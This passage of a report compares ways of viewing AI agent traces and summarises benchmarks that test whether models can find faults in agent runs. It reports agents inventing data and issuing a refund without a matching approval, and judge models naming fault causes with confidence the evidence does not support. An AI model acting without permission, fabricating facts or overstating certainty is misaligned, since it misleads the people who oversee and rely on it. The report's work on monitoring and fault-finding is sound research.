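*Transect* (2026), the AI Security Institute's post announcing its software, warns that model judgements can be wrong or misleading and that reviewers need to inspect the passages behind them. Transluce, a research organisation that makes a competing tool, similarly warns in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) that coding agents that analyse runs may misread data or pick examples that suit a misleading story, and that the finished analysis won't reveal it. Laminar's chat feature links its statements to spans, so a reviewer can check what a summary contains, but a step the summary left out has no link.

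A turn-based timeline can still hide small but important steps in a long run. In the timeline of *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for displaying models' reasoning, long phases can make short, important ones small enough to overlook. On a chart 1,200 pixels wide, each of the 580 outputs in the CRUX run would get about 2 pixels, less than the refund gets in the waterfall. Whichever view they use, reviewers should also search for every call to a tool that can pay, delete, send or change permissions, and read each call's full arguments.

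### Choosing a view

The recommendations below follow from what each view displays. The studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Jyu and colleagues did not test them.

| Question | Open first | What that view hides | Check in a second view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why was the run slow? | Waterfall | What the model was doing during a long call, and whether the call was necessary | Read the longest calls in the transcript |
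| Why is the final answer wrong? | Transcript, reading back from the answer | Text beyond the previews, and steps inside folded cards | Open the full spans in the tree and find the earliest one with the wrong value |
| Did the agent do something without permission? | Transcript, starting with the calls that pay, delete, send or change permissions | Approval spans that the viewer leaves out, and actions that have no span | Look for a matching approval in the full tree, then check the affected system's own records |
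| What happened in a run with hundreds of turns? | Turn-based timeline | Elapsed time, short steps, and anything in a turn besides its main label | Read the transcript around every sensitive call, plus a random sample of turns from each phase |
| Did parallel subagents duplicate or disrupt each other's work? | Waterfall, or a timeline grouped by agent | What the subagents told each other, and which files they shared | Open every subagent's card in the transcript and compare its instructions, actions and final message |

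## Tests of finding faults in agent traces

A view of a run is useful only if it helps someone find the fault. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often language models can find faults from an agent's trace or transcript. Their tests cover faults that leave a technical sign, such as a timeout, a retry or a failed call, and faults of judgement, such as pursuing the wrong goal or misreading evidence. When the fault is one of judgement, every call may still succeed, as in the refund run.

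### Runtime faults in Langfuse traces

*When Agentic Executions Fail* presents AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 traces recorded with Langfuse. The researchers ran five multi-agent applications, including one that writes database queries and one that assesses job candidates, and interfered with their tools, model calls, guardrails and messages between agents. Each of ten faults appears in 25 traces, and another 25 have no fault. The researchers then removed every label and marker of the interference and asked five language models to name the fault and the component responsible.

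The table shows how often two of the models included the right fault in their top three answers. Three random picks from the eleven options (ten faults and "no fault") would include the right one about seven times in 25.

| Fault | Sign in the trace | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | Error status | 25 | 24 |
| A call to another agent times out | Timeout error | 20 | 23 |
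| A tool takes 15 seconds longer | Long duration | 9 | 11 |
| A call to another agent takes 15 seconds longer | Long duration, often hidden by other work | 13 | 7 |
| An agent repeats a tool call | Three or more identical calls | 6 | 2 |
| A call reaches the wrong tool | Unexpected tool | 5 | 3 |
| A task reaches the wrong agent | Unexpected agent | 3 | 10 |
| An oversized response fills the model's context | Unusually long output | 1 | 0 |
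| A tool's result is corrupted | Altered content | 5 | 4 |
| A guardrail passes a forbidden request | A "pass" verdict | 1 | 1 |

Both models recognised errors and timeouts. On the other eight faults, their scores ranged from zero to about twice the random rate. DeepSeek-v4-pro did best on first answers, identifying the right fault 24.8% of the time, the right component 31%, and both 22%.

Of these results, the ones for slow tools come closest to testing timing data. The models could read every span's duration, yet DeepSeek listed the slow tool in fewer than half the cases. The trace, like a plain waterfall, included no normal duration for comparison. When the researchers added a fault-free run of the same task, Qwen3-14B's top-three score rose by 35 percentage points for slow tools and 55 for oversized responses.

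Comparing the trace with a normal run did not help reviewers find the guardrail fault, which is the most similar of the ten faults to the missing approval in the refund run. If the request is harmless, the guardrail also records a pass in the normal run, so the two traces look the same and a reviewer has to know the policy to find the fault.

The researchers also compared full traces, which had a median length of about 108,000 tokens, with a short version. The short version gave each span one line with its type, name, status, duration, output size, number of repeats and a brief preview of its output. DeepSeek's first answer was right 24.8% of the time with the short version and 21.6% with the full one, and the short version cost $1.91 to process instead of $16.45. The fields listed for the short version don't include parent identifiers or start times, so leaving these out did no visible harm.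 This is only weak evidence about whether the tree matters, because the short version also cut most of the text.

All ten faults come from the agents' surroundings, so AgentChaosBench doesn't test whether a reader can spot an agent's bad decision. Four of the five models that read the traces were small (at most 14 billion parameters), so stronger models may do much better.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* also injected faults, but it measured the resulting slowdown and did not test whether anyone could find the cause. The study added a one-second delay to runs of 30 programming tasks, with five runs of each task per condition. In a two-agent demonstration, delaying a model call lengthened the run by 1.05 seconds on average, and delaying a message between the agents lengthened it by 1.30 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger multi-agent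 system, the averages were 48 and 59 seconds, though the medians were 14 and 7. A one-second pause doesn't change what the models read, so part of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs.

### TRAIL's errors and later scores

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 OpenTelemetry traces in which people marked 841 errors, each on a particular span. The agents were answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark or fixing software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions account for 353 of the errors (42%). Others include invented facts, misread tool results and abandoned goals. Technical failures such as rate limits are rare, so TRAIL mostly covers faults in what the model decided or wrote. Some of the errors are minor, partly because the researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra rules, such as limits on output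 length, to provoke mistakes.

Deshpande and colleagues gave models a whole trace and asked them to list its errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in 2025. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues got much higher scores by having GPT-5.4 assess each model call and tool call separately, then each agent's work as a whole.

| Method | Right span, GAIA | Right span, SWE-bench | Right span and error type, GAIA | Right span and error type, SWE-bench |
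|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6% | 23.8% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3% | 86.0% | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The 2025 scores are out of date, but the new ones also need careful interpretation. Madvil and colleagues define the "right span" score as the share of reported error spans that people had also marked, so the errors a judge misses don't lower its score. People marked errors on 383 of the 977 GAIA spans and 192 of the 1,010 SWE-bench spans, so picking spans at random would score about 39% and 19%. The span-by-span method scores well above those figures, while GPT-5.4 with the whole trace scores below them. The span-by-span method's lead is much smaller on a separate measure that takes missed error types into account, at 0.547 against 0.434 on GAIA and 0.698 against 0.504 on SWE-bench.

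Long traces explain part of the difference. The average SWE-bench trace in TRAIL has more than 600,000 tokens, and Madvil and colleagues had to leave out 22.6% of these traces when GPT-5.4 read them whole. Spans were a ready-made way to cut a trace into pieces. The researchers did not test the same method on a plain transcript cut into steps, so we can't credit the gain to the tree or the timings.

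One GAIA trace shows why it helps to assess the whole run as well as each span. An agent had to find two airflow measurements in a YouTube video and invented them. Span-by-span checks caught the invented numbers and a badly formatted tool call, but missed the poor searching and the repeated, wasteful calls. The assessment of the whole run caught all of these faults except the badly formatted call. The judge correctly gave the final answer a low score, 2 out of 5, but its written explanation called the invented figures correct.

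Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, also found inconsistencies in TRAIL's labels. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators attributed the error to the tool span in two steps and to the model span in the next two, although the model had caused it each time. A judge that correctly attributed all four errors to the model span would be marked wrong on two of them.

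### Blame on plain transcripts

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The logs contain the conversation between agents but no span tree or durations. A judge has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Most of these mistakes are faults of judgement.

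The original scores, from GPT-4o, were low. When the model was given the right answer to the task and read the log one step at a time, it found the decisive step in 25.5% of logs with at most ten steps and 7.0% of longer logs. When it was given each log all at once, it scored 12.5% and 5.3%. Random guessing would score 19.1% and 4.2%.

A guess that is a few steps off can still help a reviewer, who can read the surrounding steps. When GPT-4o read the longer logs all at once, its guess was within five steps of the mistake 43.1% of the time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which presents a method for tracing how an error develops, reports a score of 72.8% with the same tolerance on other agent tasks.

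Later datasets have more data, and some have higher scores. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests multi-agent failures on 1,750 runs from Who&When Pro, a successor to the original collection. It leaves out the single-agent runs because models already find nearly all the faults in them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduces TraceElephant, which contains 220 failed runs and everything each agent received. GPT-4o found the decisive step in 30.3% of these runs when it could look up individual steps, and in 33.3% when it could also rerun suspect steps with a correction. These scores are well above guessing, since runs from two of TraceElephant's three systems have 25 candidate steps on average, according to *ReCast* (2026).

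TRAIL's higher scores don't show that spans work better than transcripts. A TRAIL trace has 5.7 marked errors on average, and a judge gets credit for finding any of them, while Who&When accepts only one step as correct. The tasks and models also differ.

### Removing parts of the record

Two of the studies offer a fairer comparison by giving models the same runs with parts removed. TraceElephant removed what each agent had received, then the general information about the run (the task, the agents' settings and the system's design), then both. Zhu and Pu removed one type of information at a time from their generated traces. The fault they planted, a reference to the wrong record, resembles choosing the wrong order. The ranges cover their five models.

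| Information removed | Dataset | Right step with everything | Right step without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each agent received | TraceElephant | 30% | 19% |
| General information about the run | TraceElephant | 30% | 23% |
| Both | TraceElephant | 30% | 17% |
| The reference the agent chose | Zhu and Pu | 40.3% to 100% | 0% |
| The list of what each reference means, and retrieved documents | Zhu and Pu | 40.3% to 100% | 9.0% to 66.0% |
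| Parent identifiers and other links between steps | Zhu and Pu | 40.3% to 100% | 56.2% to 100% |
| Tool inputs, results and state changes | Zhu and Pu | 40.3% to 100% | 81.2% to 100% |
| Error status and error messages | Zhu and Pu | 40.3% to 100% | 41.0% to 100% |

Without the content of the decision, 98.1% of the models' answers named a consequence of the mistake, the step that looked up the chosen reference. The equivalent in the refund run would be to blame the payment and overlook chat 2.

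Removing the links between steps did little harm, and the weakest model did better without them. The step numbers stayed visible, so the order was still clear. These workflows are also simpler than runs in which several subagents work at once, where parent identifiers might matter more.

Zhu and Pu repeated part of the test on 218 real failures from TraceElephant. The models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of the failures when given the text, and in none without it. Results from the generated traces therefore overstate how well the same models find faults in real runs.

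*When Agentic Executions Fail* shows that models can sometimes use durations, especially with a normal run for comparison. But neither study removed timing alone, so neither measured how much worse models would do without it. Neither study provides evidence that durations help models find faults of judgement.

Models can also be overconfident when information is missing. Zhu and Pu made pairs of traces that had faults with different origins but looked identical once some fields were removed. The correct response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. With the basic instructions and the more detailed version of these traces, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and the other two models every time. Asking the models to rule out alternative explanations before answering lowered the rates for the first three to 0%, 13.9%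 and 38.9%, but had no effect on the other two. A company that uses a model to review traces without text should therefore expect some confident answers that the trace can't support.

### Labels and shortcuts

The benchmarks also differ on which step is to blame. The table shows how four of them apply to the refund run. SILENT-Bench, the last in the table, covers customer-service agents in simulated airline and retail tasks.

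| Benchmark | Main kind of fault | What the label marks | Likely label in the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Judgement | The earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success | Chat 2, which chose the wrong order |
| TraceElephant | Mixed | The earliest step after which failure was certain | Chat 3, which asked for the payment |
| TRAIL | Judgement and formatting | Every span with an error | Chat 2 and chat 3 |
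| SILENT-Bench | Failures without a crash | The earliest change to the database that put the right outcome out of reach | issue_refund |

All of these labels are defensible, but a judge that answered "chat 2" would be marked wrong under two of the definitions.

Some labels also follow a pattern that a judge can exploit without understanding the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which introduces SILENT-Bench, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most failures in its data happen because the agent gives up, and by convention the label marks the point where it does. Replaying the runs confirmed a step that made the right outcome unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

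Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much a method beats the best rule based on position alone. The methods they tested did no better than that rule on failures where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly beat it on other data.

They also tested whether a model could detect that a run had failed. Mistral-24B labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by its confidence placed a failed run above a successful one about 43% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking them by number of steps did better, at 72%. Measurements of the agent model's internal activity reached 79%, but ordinary traces don't contain them. A company whose agents lack a final check like the one in Zhu and Pu's traces should expect something closer to these results.

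Dataset builders may also make the task easier by choosing clear cases. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) started with 2,790 research runs and found errors in 1,890, but kept only 1,000 for its benchmark. Each error had to be verifiable from the run itself. That would exclude a case where the agent relied on a false record that nothing else in the run contradicted.

### Human reviewers

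People made the labels for three of these datasets, and the work was slow.

| Dataset | Time | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | 30 to 40 minutes to label a trace, or about two hours with four rounds of checking | In a review of 63 traces, labels changed on about 5% of spans |
| Who&When | 84.3 hours for 184 logs, or about 27 minutes each | Annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels |
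| TraceElephant | Not reported | Before discussion, 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance |

TRAIL's 5% comes from an easier task than the other figures, so it is not clearly a better result. Its checkers reviewed existing labels, whereas TraceElephant's annotators chose theirs independently. TRAIL's annotators also did not check facts outside the trace, while those for Who&When sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used.

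At two hours per trace, a company whose agent runs 1,000 times a day would need about 250 people working eight-hour days to check every run as thoroughly as TRAIL's annotators did. But spending two hours to review a single disputed refund is practical.

None of these studies had people review the same agent runs in a waterfall and in another view, so none compares the views on accuracy, time or confidence. TRAIL's annotators went through spans in order and Who&When's read conversation logs, but the runs and labelling tasks differed too much for their times to show which format is faster. The viewer experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Jyu and colleagues did not include a waterfall.
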